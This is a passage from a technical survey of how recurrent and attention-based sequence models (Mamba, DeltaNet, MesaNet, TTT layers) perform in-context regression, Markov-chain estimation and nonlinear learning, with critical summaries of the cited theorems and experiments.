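Recursive least squares, a classical algorithm, keeps a second matrix P_t, the inverse of Σ k_i k_iᵀ + Λ, where Λ is a small regulariser:

P_t = P_(t−1) − (P_(t−1) k_t)(P_(t−1) k_t)ᵀ / (1 + k_tᵀ P_(t−1) k_t)

M_t = M_(t−1) + (v_t − M_(t−1) k_t)(P_t k_t)ᵀ

The second line is the delta rule with the number β_t replaced by a matrix. The matrix makes steps shorter in directions where earlier keys were large or numerous. As Λ shrinks towards zero, the rule's estimate after any two of the three examples, in any order, approaches (1, −2).

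An early version of the Mesa layer computed its weights this way. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, give two reasons for abandoning the method. With a forget gate, each step divides P by the gate, so P can grow without bound. And they know of no way to compute P for many tokens in parallel, which makes training slow. Their new Mesa layer stores the two sums themselves,

G_t = γ_t G_(t−1) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

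H_t = γ_t H_(t−1) + β_t k_t k_tᵀ

and moves the inversion to the read-out, G_t (H_t + Λ)⁻¹ q_t. A standard iterative solver, the conjugate gradient method, approximates the inverse times q_t. With no iterations, the layer reduces to gated linear attention. Each iteration multiplies a vector by H_t, so it works from totals and never needs the earlier examples again. Sushma and colleagues had to spread such corrections over several layers, but here they happen inside one. Both sums follow rules linear in the previous state, so the Mesa layer still counts as an SSM, with an expensive read-out.

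The solution is optimal only for the regularised problem. Von Oswald and colleagues keep every entry of Λ at 0.25 or above for stability. On the three-point example, setting Λ to 0.25 would give the solution (0.74, −1.66).

An exact least-squares solution can still predict poorly if the dynamics change partway through a sequence. Wang and colleagues tested several layers, without any trained parameters, on a sequence of 256 keys with 64 entries each, in which the dynamics changed after the first quarter. Least squares with equal weights still had a high error after the change because it could not discount the old data. Linear attention did worst, while softmax attention adapted quickly because the old keys were unlike the new queries.

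### A small network as the state

Test-time training (TTT) layers change the family of functions instead. Their memory can be a small neural network f with weights θ, and the layer trains it as it reads:

θ_t = θ_(t−1) − β_t ∇_θ ½‖v_t − f_θ(k_t)‖²

If f is a matrix, this update is the delta rule. In practice, the layers compute gradients for a block of tokens at a time. Titans, a related design, adds momentum, so each update also includes part of the previous ones. With a nonlinear f, the update is no longer linear in the old state, so these layers are not SSMs. There is also no fixed set of sums from which to solve for θ exactly, so the layers have to use gradient steps.

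The table compares one head whose keys and values have n numbers each.

| Rule | Contents of the state | Size | Size at n = 128 | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, Mamba-2 | Sum of v kᵀ | n² | 16,384 | Order n² |
| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | Current weights | n² | 16,384 | Order n² |
| Recursive least squares | Weights and inverse covariance | n² + n(n+1)/2 | 24,640 | Order n² |
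| Mesa layer, s solver steps | Sums of v kᵀ and k kᵀ | 2n² as stored | 32,768 | Order s n² |
| TTT with one hidden layer of width 4n | Weights of the network | 8n² | 131,072 | Order n², about eight times as much |

Titans must also store the momentum, which doubles the state's size for the same network. The hidden width of 4n is only an example, but using a network as memory can easily make the state several times larger, though it still has a fixed number of bits. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, counts the inner network's parameters as state and proves a limit on how many arbitrary pairs any such model can recall.

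### What the better rules gain in trained models

Yang and colleagues compared three of these rules in language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained one item hidden in a long text, and the model had to return it. The scores are percentages.

| Hidden item and prompt length | Mamba-2 | DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key, 8K tokens | 30.4 | 98.8 | 91.8 |
| Number, 4K tokens | 56.2 | 18.6 | 92.2 |
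| Long random identifier, 2K tokens | 47.6 | 47.0 | 84.2 |
| Long random identifier, 4K tokens | 4.6 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

A model with only decay loses the pass-key over a long text, while one with only error correction fails to retrieve the number. A model with both does well on both tasks, but its accuracy on the number still drops to 29.6% at 8K tokens. These prompts test whether an item survives in the state, which is only part of what in-context regression requires.

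von Oswald and colleagues ran a broader comparison. They trained models of about one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, with the same data and the same surrounding architecture, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. Only the layer that mixes information across tokens differed, so "Mamba-2" here means its recurrence and not the original block. The recall column averages accuracy on six question-answering and extraction benchmarks. In the last column, the model restores scrambled words after 100 examples.

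| Layer | In-context recall (%) | Unscrambling, 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| Gated linear attention | 39.6 | 7.3 |
| DeltaNet | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet leads the recurrent models in both columns, but only modestly on recall. Gated linear attention differs from Mamba-2 here only by an input gate, and that gate accounts for nearly half of MesaNet's advantage over Mamba-2. MesaNet's state is also twice as large as DeltaNet's, so its lead over DeltaNet could come from a better update rule or from more memory. The Transformer is still ten points ahead on recall, which requires returning particular items. MesaNet matched the Transformer on a synthetic benchmark in which the model infers the grammar of an artificial language from samples. A better summary can help there because a grammar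 is a compact rule, unlike a list of unrelated facts.

MesaNet needs a lot of compute because its solver runs many iterations per token, 30 in the main results. Stopping each solve once it was accurate enough cut the average to about nine iterations with no loss in performance. In most layers, one or two heads needed more iterations as the text grew longer, and those heads often retained almost all earlier information.

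### The Kalman filter and the claim of Bayes-optimality

Recursive least squares is a special case of the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a hidden quantity z_t from noisy measurements u_t. The filter assumes that both follow linear rules with Gaussian noise, z_t = A z_(t−1) + noise and u_t = C z_t + noise. After each measurement it corrects its estimate:

ẑ_t = A ẑ_(t−1) + K_t (u_t − C A ẑ_(t−1))

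The term in brackets is the prediction error, or innovation. The gain K_t is large when the estimate is uncertain compared with the measurement, and the filter computes it from a covariance matrix that it updates at every step. If z is a fixed weight vector, C the current input and u the label, the filter is recursive least squares. If the weights drift, the filter raises its uncertainty between examples, so old examples count for less, as they do under a forget gate. Mamba computes its gates from the input alone. *KOSS* (2025) describes a selective SSM whose gain depends on the innovation, and therefore also on the state.

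Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, make the much stronger claim that a selective SSM trained on enough linear-Gaussian processes converges to the best possible prediction as the prompt grows. Each prompt comes from a process with unknown A, C and noise levels, and the model has to predict the next measurement. The best possible prediction averages over the possible values of the unknown parameters, weighted by their probability given the prompt.

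Their first step is a lemma for known parameters, which states that a selective SSM can make its state equal to the Kalman estimate. The coefficient they print for the old state, A − K_t C, should be A − K_t C A, which is easy to correct. The gain K_t is a harder problem because it changes with the step number t. The proof uses gates that depend on a counter stored in the state, but the model they define computes its gates from the current token only. K_t eventually settles to a constant, after which the filter is a recurrence with fixed coefficients. A non-selective SSM can run that too, so the lemma does not show a benefit of selection.

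The theorem for unknown parameters assumes that the network is sufficiently expressive, that training reaches a global optimum, and that the number of training tasks goes to infinity. It also assumes that the processes are observable and controllable, and that the prior covers all parameter values. Convergence then follows because the conditional mean is the function with the lowest expected squared error. This argument applies to any sufficiently expressive network, including a Transformer. The theorem assumes, rather than proves, the part that matters for an SSM, which is that a fixed-size state can hold what the prediction needs. This is a strong assumption because, unlike in regression, the evidence generally doesn't reduce to a fixed list of sums when z_t is hidden and the parameters are unknown. Zhang and Xing also claim that the model reaches the best possible rate of convergence,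 but they assert the decisive step, that the state becomes a sufficient statistic in the limit, without deriving it.

A second theorem shows that selective SSMs have an unbounded advantage over a predictor meant to represent Transformers when the measurement noise is strongly correlated over time. This predictor chooses the single answer y that minimises Σ‖y − u_i‖² + λ‖y‖², which is a shrunken average of all past measurements. The average ignores their order, so it cannot track a moving signal. Real Transformers receive position information and can weight recent tokens more heavily, so the theorem does not apply to them.

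In the experiments, a one-layer selective SSM with about 4,200 parameters came close to the optimal error with 32 measurements as context, while a linear attention layer of similar size, without positional encoding, levelled off at a higher error. The result supports the narrower claim that a small selective SSM can learn to filter well when the parameters are unknown.

### How much memory any learner needs

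Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that no cleverer rule can do without the covariance matrix in parity learning, a close relative of regression. The learner must find an unknown string of n bits. Each example is a random n-bit string, labeled by whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even. This is linear regression with arithmetic modulo 2. Any algorithm with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs exponentially many examples. With (n+1)² bits, about n + 1 examples suffice because the learner can store the equations and solve them, as *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) explains.

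The known result for ordinary regression is milder. *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error* (Sharan, Sidford and Valiant, 2019) shows that, for sufficiently small ε, an algorithm with at most d²/4 bits needs on the order of d log log(1/ε) examples to find the weights to within ε. With on the order of d² log(1/ε) bits, d examples are enough. The inputs are Gaussian with uncorrelated entries, and the noise is at most 2^(−d/5), a limit that *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes as crucial for the proof. The smaller memory therefore raises the proven requirement only by a factor of log log(1/ε), which grows extremely slowly as ε shrinks. Without noise, the normalised delta rule stores d numbers and needs on the order of d log(1/ε) examples, so the theorem still allows for a rule that needs fewer examples with the same memory.

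Both bounds hold for any learner that reads its examples once, regardless of its update rule or how much it computes, so they cover SSMs, DeltaNet and TTT layers. A weaker bound applies to models that read the prompt twice. According to *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023), a two-pass parity learner with memory well below n^1.5 bits still needs a number of examples that grows exponentially in √n.

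Neither bound restricts models much at the sizes used in experiments. For d = 20, the regression bound applies only to memories of at most 100 bits, which is less than the 320 bits needed to store the 20 weights at 16 bits each. The recurrent state of Mamba-2.8B holds 84 million bits. That is less than d²/4 only when a regression has more than about 18,300 input variables, and less than n²/25 only when a parity is on more than about 45,800 bits. These theorems therefore don't explain why such a model might fail to learn a 20-bit parity from its prompt.

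## Markov chains: the state as a table of counts

A one-layer SSM does worse than least squares because regression inputs overlap and a running sum can't correct for the overlap. Symbols from a small alphabet don't have this problem, since a network can give each symbol its own direction. The best prediction for a Markov chain over such symbols requires only counting, which a single Mamba layer can do.

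In a Markov chain of order k, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the last k symbols, called the context. A binary chain of order 1 has two parameters, the probability of a 1 after a 0 and the probability of a 1 after a 1. Bondaschi and colleagues drew new values for these parameters uniformly between 0 and 1 for each prompt, and trained networks to predict each next symbol.

### The add-β estimator

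Suppose the current context has occurred n times before, and symbol j followed it n_j times. The raw frequency n_j/n assigns probability 0 to any symbol that has not yet followed the context, and if that symbol then appears, the log loss is infinite. The add-β estimator, also called Laplace smoothing, avoids this by adding a constant to every count. With S symbols it is

P(next symbol is j) = (n_j + β) / (n + Sβ)

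The right β depends on how the chains are drawn. If their transition probabilities are drawn uniformly, β is 1. In the binary case, the probability p of a 1 then has a posterior density proportional to p^(n_1) (1 − p)^(n_0), with mean (n_1 + 1)/(n + 2). Predicting this mean minimises the expected log loss. The estimator uses only the counts for the current context because each context has its own independent probabilities. It is exactly optimal only if the first k symbols don't depend on those probabilities, since otherwise those symbols would also be evidence about the chain.

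### One layer against two

A one-layer Mamba-2 model matched this estimator closely on binary chains of orders 1 to 4. A one-layer Transformer failed to match it, and Bondaschi and colleagues show its predictions staying near 0.5 throughout the prompt. A two-layer Transformer followed the estimator, but less closely than Mamba-2 did.

The Transformer needs its second layer because the first computes keys and values from single tokens. If the current symbol is 0, one layer can find the earlier 0s, but the values at those positions describe the 0s and not the symbols that came next. With two layers, the first can copy the previous token into each position, and the second can find the positions that follow a 0 and read the symbols there, a mechanism called an induction head. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved that a one-layer Transformer can compute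 the frequencies after three-symbol contexts only if its width or number of heads grows almost in proportion to the prompt's length.

The growing cache plays no part in this difference. Linear attention, which has a fixed-size state, performed about as well as softmax attention.

Bondaschi and colleagues also trained Mamba only on chains with probabilities below ½ and then tested it on chains with probabilities above ½. Its predictions differed from the optimal ones by 0.378 at the first symbol, 0.098 at the 50th and 0.007 at the 100th. The training range affected early predictions, but the counts from the prompt soon outweighed it.

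### How a Mamba layer counts

Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified Mamba layer can compute the add-β estimator exactly for first-order chains with any number of symbols. They keep the convolution and the recurrence, but remove the output gate, the feed-forward network and the ReLUs (functions that set negative numbers to zero). The simplified model divides its final scores by their sum instead of applying a softmax.

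The layer uses the recurrence given earlier, H_t = a_t H_(t−1) + x̃_t b_tᵀ, with the decay a_t fixed at 1. The vector x̃_t has a 1 in the position of the current symbol and 0 elsewhere. The write vector b_t marks the previous symbol in the same way, which is possible because the convolution looks back one token. Each step therefore adds 1 to the single entry of the state that counts transitions from the previous symbol to the current one. The read vector c_t marks the current symbol and retrieves the counts of the symbols that have followed it. A connection that bypasses the layer adds β to each count, and the final division turns the results into probabilities.

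The state changes as follows over the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. Each pair of numbers is one row of a 2 × 2 table. The first number counts the 0s that followed that row's symbol, and the second counts the 1s.

| Token | Transition written | Row for 0 | Row for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 → 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 |
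| 0 | 1 → 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 0 | 0 → 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |
| 0 | 1 → 0 | 1, 3 | 3, 0 |

The last symbol is 0, so the layer reads the first row, (1, 3). Adding 1 to each count gives (2, 4), and dividing by 6 gives a probability of 2/3 for a 1. A model that counted only single symbols would favour a 0, since five of the eight symbols are 0s. If the sequence had stopped one token earlier, on a 1, the row would have been (2, 0) and the probability of another 1 would have been ¼, even though no 1 had yet followed a 1.

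The trained weights resemble this construction. The product of write and read vectors was close to zero whenever they referred to different symbols, and the part of the output that doesn't depend on the counts had converged to β = 1. The decay settled at about 0.996, which is close to 1 but still halves the weight of a transition after 173 further tokens, so the trained state is a tally that gives older transitions less weight. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) found an equivalent circuit in Mamba models trained to return stored values. It also uses the previous token as the write vector and the current token as the value.

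### Clearing the table at a switch

A fixed chain never requires forgetting, so it doesn't need Mamba's selective decay. To test the decay, Bondaschi and colleagues added a third symbol, a switch, which appeared with probability 0.01 at each step. After every switch, the sequence continued with newly drawn transition probabilities, so the best strategy was to discard all earlier counts. The trained layer did this by setting its decay to 0 at the switch symbol and keeping it near 1 everywhere else. The switch symbol makes the reset easy because the decay depends on the current input. If the probabilities changed without a marker, no single token would show that the old counts were out of date.

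### What the convolution contributes

Without the convolution, a one-layer Mamba model failed to learn the task. Making the layer wider didn't help. The loss exceeded the optimum by 0.113 at width 10, 0.158 at width 100 and 0.140 at width 1,000. Removing the gating or the ReLUs did much less harm. A second layer made up for the missing convolution, as it does in a Transformer. A one-layer Transformer solved the task once it had a convolution on its keys, queries and values.

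A layer without a convolution can fail to distinguish sequences with different transitions. For example, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 both contain three 0s and three 1s and end in 1. If each write depends on one token and the decay is 1, both sequences leave the same state, so the layer must make the same prediction. But the add-1 estimator gives a probability of ¼ for another 1 after the first sequence and ¾ after the second. A decay below 1 could separate the two states by weighting recent tokens more heavily, but the state would then lose the counts.

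For a chain of order k, the layer has to write a context of k symbols together with the symbol that followed, so the convolution needs a window of at least k + 1 tokens. In the experiments, the loss dropped to near the optimum once the window reached this size. The read vector needs only k tokens, because it identifies the context before the next symbol arrives. Mamba's usual window of four tokens would let a single layer handle chains up to order 3.

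Other tasks don't always need the convolution. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), a one-layer Mamba model scored 99% on a recall test with its convolution and 98% without it, while adding a convolution to one-layer attention raised its score from 2% to 99%. Mamba may do well without the convolution because its decay depends on the current token and multiplies what the previous token added to the state, which also lets neighbouring tokens interact.

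### The convolution in language models

Bondaschi and colleagues repeated the ablation on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with larger models on web text. The table gives perplexities, which are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Parameters | Without convolution | With convolution | Source |
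|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 14.5 million | 30.68 | 27.55 | Bondaschi and colleagues |
| Transformer | 14.5 million | 29.28 | 28.67 | Bondaschi and colleagues |
| Mamba-2, 12 layers | 110 million | 21.46 | 21.38 | Bondaschi and colleagues |
| Mamba-2 | 306 million | 20.26 | 19.30 | Sieberling and colleagues |
| Gated DeltaNet | 305 million | 18.93 | 18.75 | Sieberling and colleagues |
| Transformer | 305 million | 19.12 | 18.66 | Sieberling and colleagues |

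In the smallest Mamba-2 model, removing the convolution raises perplexity by 11%, and removing the decay raises it more, to 32.16. The convolution hardly matters in the 12-layer model, and Bondaschi and colleagues suggest that other layers take over its role. But depth doesn't always make the convolution redundant, since removing it from the larger Mamba-2 model of Sieberling and colleagues still raises perplexity by 5%. The benefit is less clear in that model's average accuracy on 11 tasks, which was slightly higher without the convolution (46.4% against 45.8%).

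Gated DeltaNet depends less on the convolution. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that removing the convolution raised that model's final validation loss only from 3.929 to 3.942. When *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) added parts of Mamba-2 to plain linear attention one at a time, the convolution was the second most useful. Most of its gain came with a window of two tokens, the same number that first-order counting needs.

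Mamba-3 (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) has no separate convolution. Each step writes the previous token's contribution to the state again, along with the current token's. Factors that depend on the current token scale both contributions, so neighbouring tokens still interact as they enter the state. Together with constant terms added to the write and read vectors, this update was enough to replace the convolution in the paper's language models.

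### Longer contexts

The exact construction covers only first-order chains. For higher orders, the evidence that one layer suffices comes from training experiments. Bondaschi and colleagues leave open how training arrives at the solution, whatever the order of the chain.

The proof doesn't extend directly to order 2, where the state must count triples of symbols. In the simplified layer, x̃_t and b_t are each weighted sums of single-token vectors, so their product can record which pairs occur together but not which triples. The full layer applies a ReLU after the convolution, which can produce a signal for a particular combination of two symbols.

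The table also grows quickly, because a binary chain of order k has 2^k contexts. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that every recurrent model faces this growth. If the state has d numbers of p bits each, and the predictions stay within ε of the add-1 estimator on all sufficiently long prompts, then

d·p ≥ 2^k (1 − 3ε) log₂(1/ε)

The proof considers the state just before the last k symbols arrive. Those symbols may form any of the 2^k contexts, so the state must already contain a good estimate for each one. The probabilities are independent, so each estimate needs a separate log₂(1/ε) bits, roughly. Because d is the number of values in the whole state, the bound holds for any depth and any update rule.

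For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1,024 × 0.97 × 6.64, or about 6,600 bits, which is 413 numbers at 16 bits each. The formula seems slightly too strict, because fifty evenly spaced values come within 0.01 of every probability, and choosing among fifty takes 5.6 bits per context, while the formula gives 6.4. The requirement still grows in proportion to 2^k. With either figure, a binary chain would have to be of order 24 before the requirement exceeded the 84 million bits in the recurrent state of Mamba-2.8B.

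Small trained models reach their limit much earlier. A width of 2^k was enough for order k, and a model of width 4 learned order 2 but failed at order 3. Its state was a 4 × 4 matrix, which has enough entries for the 16 counts at order 3. It probably failed because the eight contexts need eight mutually orthogonal write vectors, and at most four vectors with four entries can be mutually orthogonal.

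Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a transformer with three layers and one head per layer that computes the raw frequencies for any order k. Its width depends only on the number of symbols S, so it doesn't have to grow with 2^k, and its numbers need on the order of log T + k bits for a prompt of T tokens. Ekbote, Bondaschi and colleagues (*What One Cannot, Two Can*, 2025) reduced this to two layers of width 6S + 3. Their first layer adds up the last k symbols with weights 3, 9, 27 and so on, which gives every context a distinct code, and the second attends to the positions whose codes match the current context.

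This saves width, but not necessarily memory. With two symbols the width is 15, so two layers store 60 numbers per token. A prompt needs at least 10,240 symbols for each of the 1,024 contexts of order 10 to occur ten times, and the cache then holds about 614,000 numbers, compared with 2,048 counts in the full table. The cache can be smaller than the table on prompts too short for most contexts to occur, but the lower bound applies only to long prompts.

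The bound also assumes that the probabilities after one context are unrelated to those after any other. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) studies Transformers on such chains and on a second kind, in which the probabilities after a long context resemble those after its last few symbols. There, counts for short contexts help predict what follows long ones, so a model with too little room for the full table could still make useful predictions from a smaller table.

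## Nonlinear functions and corrupted examples: gates that reweight what is stored

When a Mamba layer counts the transitions of a fixed Markov chain, it should weight every transition equally. Other prompts need weights that differ between examples, either because the labels depend nonlinearly on the inputs or because some examples are wrong. A gated recurrence can provide such weights.

### The weight of one example

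In its averaging form, the Mamba recurrence is h_t = (1 − s_t) h_(t−1) + s_t u_t, where u_t is what token t writes. The gate s_t, earlier called g_t, is the sigmoid of a linear function of the token. Substituting the recurrence into itself gives the state after T tokens:

h_T = Σ_i G_i u_i, with G_i = s_i (1 − s_(i+1)) ⋯ (1 − s_T)

An example's weight G_i is its input gate multiplied by the decay at every later token. If each token holds an input and its label, the prediction for a query is Σ_i G_i y_i (b_i·c), which is linear attention with a weight on each example. The weights add up to at most 1, so giving one example more weight leaves less for the others.

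Shandirasegaran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this form in *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* and prove that training a one-layer model to classify whole sequences can make its gate favour informative tokens. In a prompt of labelled examples, the gate can also depend on the label, which makes the product s_i y_i a nonlinear function of the label. This nonlinearity matters when a plain sum of y_i x_i contains no useful information.

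### A direction that the plain sum misses

In a single-index model, the label y is g(β·x) plus a little noise, where β is a hidden direction of length 1. β changes from prompt to prompt, while g stays the same. A network can therefore learn g during training, but it has to infer β from the prompt.

For standard Gaussian inputs, the average of y x approaches aβ, where a is the average of z g(z) over a standard Gaussian number z. The factor a measures the linear part of g. For the sine, a is 0.61, so the average points along β. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, a is 3 − 3 = 0, so β cannot be recovered from the average, however long the prompt.

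Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* that, on large problems, ungated linear attention learns only the linear part of g, and the rest acts as extra noise. Even with unlimited data, this leaves 15% of the labels' variance unexplained for the sine and all of it for the cubic.

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) finds that if g has a linear part, a model with a nonlinear function after the attention layer needs only on the order of d examples to learn all of g. If the model instead has fixed nonlinear features before the attention layer, learning the degree-k part of g takes on the order of d^k examples. The gate is therefore most useful when g has no linear part.

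Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025), in *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, use a gate that reads only the label, s = sigmoid(y/ρ + b). They make b so negative that every gate stays close to 0 and later tokens cause almost no decay. In this range the sigmoid is nearly an exponential, so, up to a constant factor, the layer replaces the label y in its sum with

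y e^(y/ρ) = y + y²/ρ + y³/(2ρ²) + …

For the cubic, the first term still contributes nothing. But the average of y³ z is 324, so the third term alone adds 162β/ρ² to the average, and β can be recovered from a sum.

Even functions need one more step. If g(z) = z² − 1, the inputs x and −x have the same label, so no function of the label correlates with x. Oh and colleagues therefore add the squares and pairwise products of the input entries as features. The model can then recover β up to its sign, which is enough for an even function. For d = 32 there are 561 features in total, and the state keeps one gated sum for each. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) used similar features with linear Transformers.

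The layer compares the query's features with these sums to produce a single number that depends on β·x, or on its square if g is even. A small feed-forward network, which learned the shape of g during training, then turns this number into a prediction. *Test time training enhances in-context learning of nonlinear functions* (2025) covers the case where g also changes from prompt to prompt, but its method retrains the feed-forward network on each prompt, so the method is not in-context learning.

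The gated layer stores far fewer numbers than an exact summary would need. With Gaussian noise, the squared error of a candidate β is a polynomial in β, and its coefficients are sums over the examples. For the cubic, with β in eight known dimensions, about 1,800 such sums form a sufficient statistic. The gated layer keeps 45 sums for the same dimensions, which is enough to estimate β but not to use the examples optimally.

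### How many examples the nonlinear task needs

Two numbers describe how hard it is to recover β from examples labeled using g. Both use the Hermite polynomials z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other when z is Gaussian. The information exponent is the lowest degree at which g correlates with one of these polynomials, so it is 3 for z³ − 3z. The generative exponent, from *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024), is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can give. For polynomials it is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise. It can be higher for other functions, such as 4 for z² exp(−z²), according to *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026).

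In the table, β lies in an r-dimensional subspace that is the same in every prompt. Each entry gives the exponent of d or r, up to a constant factor.

| Method | Examples in the prompt | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method (regression on fixed nonlinear features) | Power of d set by the degree of g | None |
| Linear Transformer | Power of r set by the degree | Power of d set by the information exponent |
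| Softmax Transformer | Power of r set by the generative exponent | Power of d set by the information exponent |
| Mamba | Power of r set by the generative exponent | Power of d set by the generative exponent |

*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (2024) gives the linear Transformer result. It improves on the kernel method because pretraining finds the subspace, but the number of examples needed still depends on the degree of g. In *Nonlinear transformers can perform inference-time feature learning*, Nishikawa, Song and colleagues (2025) use a softmax Transformer whose attention weights contain the factor exp(y_i/ρ), which works almost the same way as Mamba's gate. They also found that the number of examples a six-layer GPT-2 needed to learn the cubic grew roughly as d^1.15, while their lower bound for kernel methods grows as d³.

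The entries for trained networks are amounts that suffice, so Mamba's smaller pretraining requirement doesn't prove that Transformers need more. The bounds are also far from practical sizes. When the generative exponent is 1, Mamba's theorem requires r³ examples in a test prompt, or 512 for r = 8, before constants and logarithms. It also requires on the order of r⁶d¹⁶ examples in each training prompt, or about 10²⁹ for r = 8 and d = 32.

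Oh and colleagues trained standard models at those two sizes with 64 examples per prompt. A 12-layer Mamba and a six-layer GPT-2 performed about equally well on the cubic, and both beat a kernel method given only the eight relevant dimensions. Doubling r hurt both models, while halving d made little difference. This fits the theory, but a 12-layer Mamba has other ways to transform labels, so the experiment does not isolate the gate's effect. When the training prompts had only 16 examples, GPT-2 became much worse and Mamba did not. Oh and colleagues connect this with Mamba's smaller pretraining requirement. But the test prompts had up to 40 examples, and GPT-2's position embeddings would not have been trained beyond the 16th example, which could explain at least part of the drop.

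The theorem simplifies the model considerably. It has one Mamba layer, each token contains an input's features together with its label, and g is a fixed polynomial. The gate parameters are fixed, and the product of the write and read weights is a diagonal matrix. Training takes a single gradient step on that diagonal and then fits the output weights of the feed-forward network separately. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable gate makes the task learnable, but not that training would find the gate. (*On the Importance of Gating* (2026) studies how a gate's initial value affects training.)

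### Closing the gate on a corrupted example

For corrupted examples, the gate must instead close on particular tokens. Suppose inputs with pattern A have the label +1 and inputs with pattern B have −1. The query and the third example both contain A, but the third example has the wrong label and a phrase that appears only in corrupted examples. The product b_i·c is 1 if example i has the query's pattern and 0 otherwise.

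| Example | Label | b_i·c | Equal weights | Gate ½ throughout | Gate 0 on example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | +1 | 1 | 1 | ⅛ | ¼ |
| 2: B | −1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ | ½ |
| 3: A, corrupted | −1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Score for the query | | | 0 | −⅜ | +¼ |

Equal weights give a tie. A constant gate gives the wrong answer because the corrupted example is the most recent. Closing the gate on it gives the right one. (The query's own gate would scale all the scores equally, without changing their signs.)

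Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* that training can find such a gate in a one-layer Mamba. Each input combines a pattern that determines the label with an irrelevant one, and all patterns are orthogonal. In training, a fraction p of the examples also contain an outlier pattern and have random labels. In testing, the fraction is α, and their labels may follow any rule. For example, an attacker might insert "James Bond" into film reviews and label them all positive.

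The guarantee for Mamba holds if α is below both 1 and p × l_train/l_test, where l_train and l_test are the numbers of examples in the training and test prompts. Without the gate, the layer is a linear Transformer, and the guarantee holds for α below ½, because corrupted labels can outweigh the clean ones when they are the majority. Under Mamba's limit, a test prompt may contain about as many outliers as a training prompt did, so α can approach 1 only if the training prompts contain many outliers or are longer than the test prompts. If the prompts are equally long and p is 0.4, Mamba's guarantee covers only α below 0.4, a lower limit than the linear Transformer's ½. Both limits are sufficient conditions, so a model may still work beyond them.

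The theorem for Mamba also requires the test outliers to resemble those from training. Each must contain a combination of the training outliers whose coefficients have a positive sum, and must be at least as strong as the training outliers. The query must be clean, and the prompt must have enough clean examples. Mamba also needs more training steps than the linear Transformer, by a factor proportional to the prompt length.

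In a synthetic test with 20 examples per prompt and p = 0.6, Mamba's error stayed below 1% until α was close to 0.8, while the linear Transformer failed once α exceeded ½. The gap was smaller on real film reviews. When three quarters of the examples contained "James Bond" and these outliers were at random positions, Mamba scored 73.9% and the linear Transformer 70.0%.

Softmax attention removes most of Mamba's advantage. The table shows accuracies for three-layer models on synthetic prompts in which half the examples were outliers.

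| Position of the outliers | Mamba (%) | Linear attention (%) | Softmax attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the query | 99.7 | 93.7 | 99.4 |
| Random | 99.7 | 94.1 | 99.3 |
| Closest to the query | 82.7 | 94.0 | 99.3 |

With 80% outliers at random positions, the softmax model still scored 95.6%, compared with 67.8% for linear attention.

Li, Lu and colleagues attribute Mamba's drop in accuracy in the last row to the decay of clean examples farther from the query. But a fully closed gate causes no decay, so the trained gates must let some of each outlier through. With a gate of ½ for each of ten clean examples and 0.1 for each of ten outliers, the outliers get less than 0.1% of the total weight if they come first, but 65% if they come last. Li, Lu and colleagues raised the accuracy in the last row to 95.5% by placing the outliers next to the query in the second half of training.

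Even among clean examples, the trained gate gives more weight to recent ones. Under the theory, the weight can halve with each step back to an earlier clean example, which makes the weighted average only about as precise as an equally weighted average of three examples. This is enough when one clean match determines the label, but it would be a poor way to estimate regression weights from noisy data.

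### Weighted gradient descent

For regression, Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, describe exactly what the weights do. They study gated linear attention without a separate input gate, so an example's weight ω_i is the product of the later decays alone. With one decay per token, the layer predicts x·ŵ for a query x, where

ŵ = P Σ_i ω_i y_i x_i

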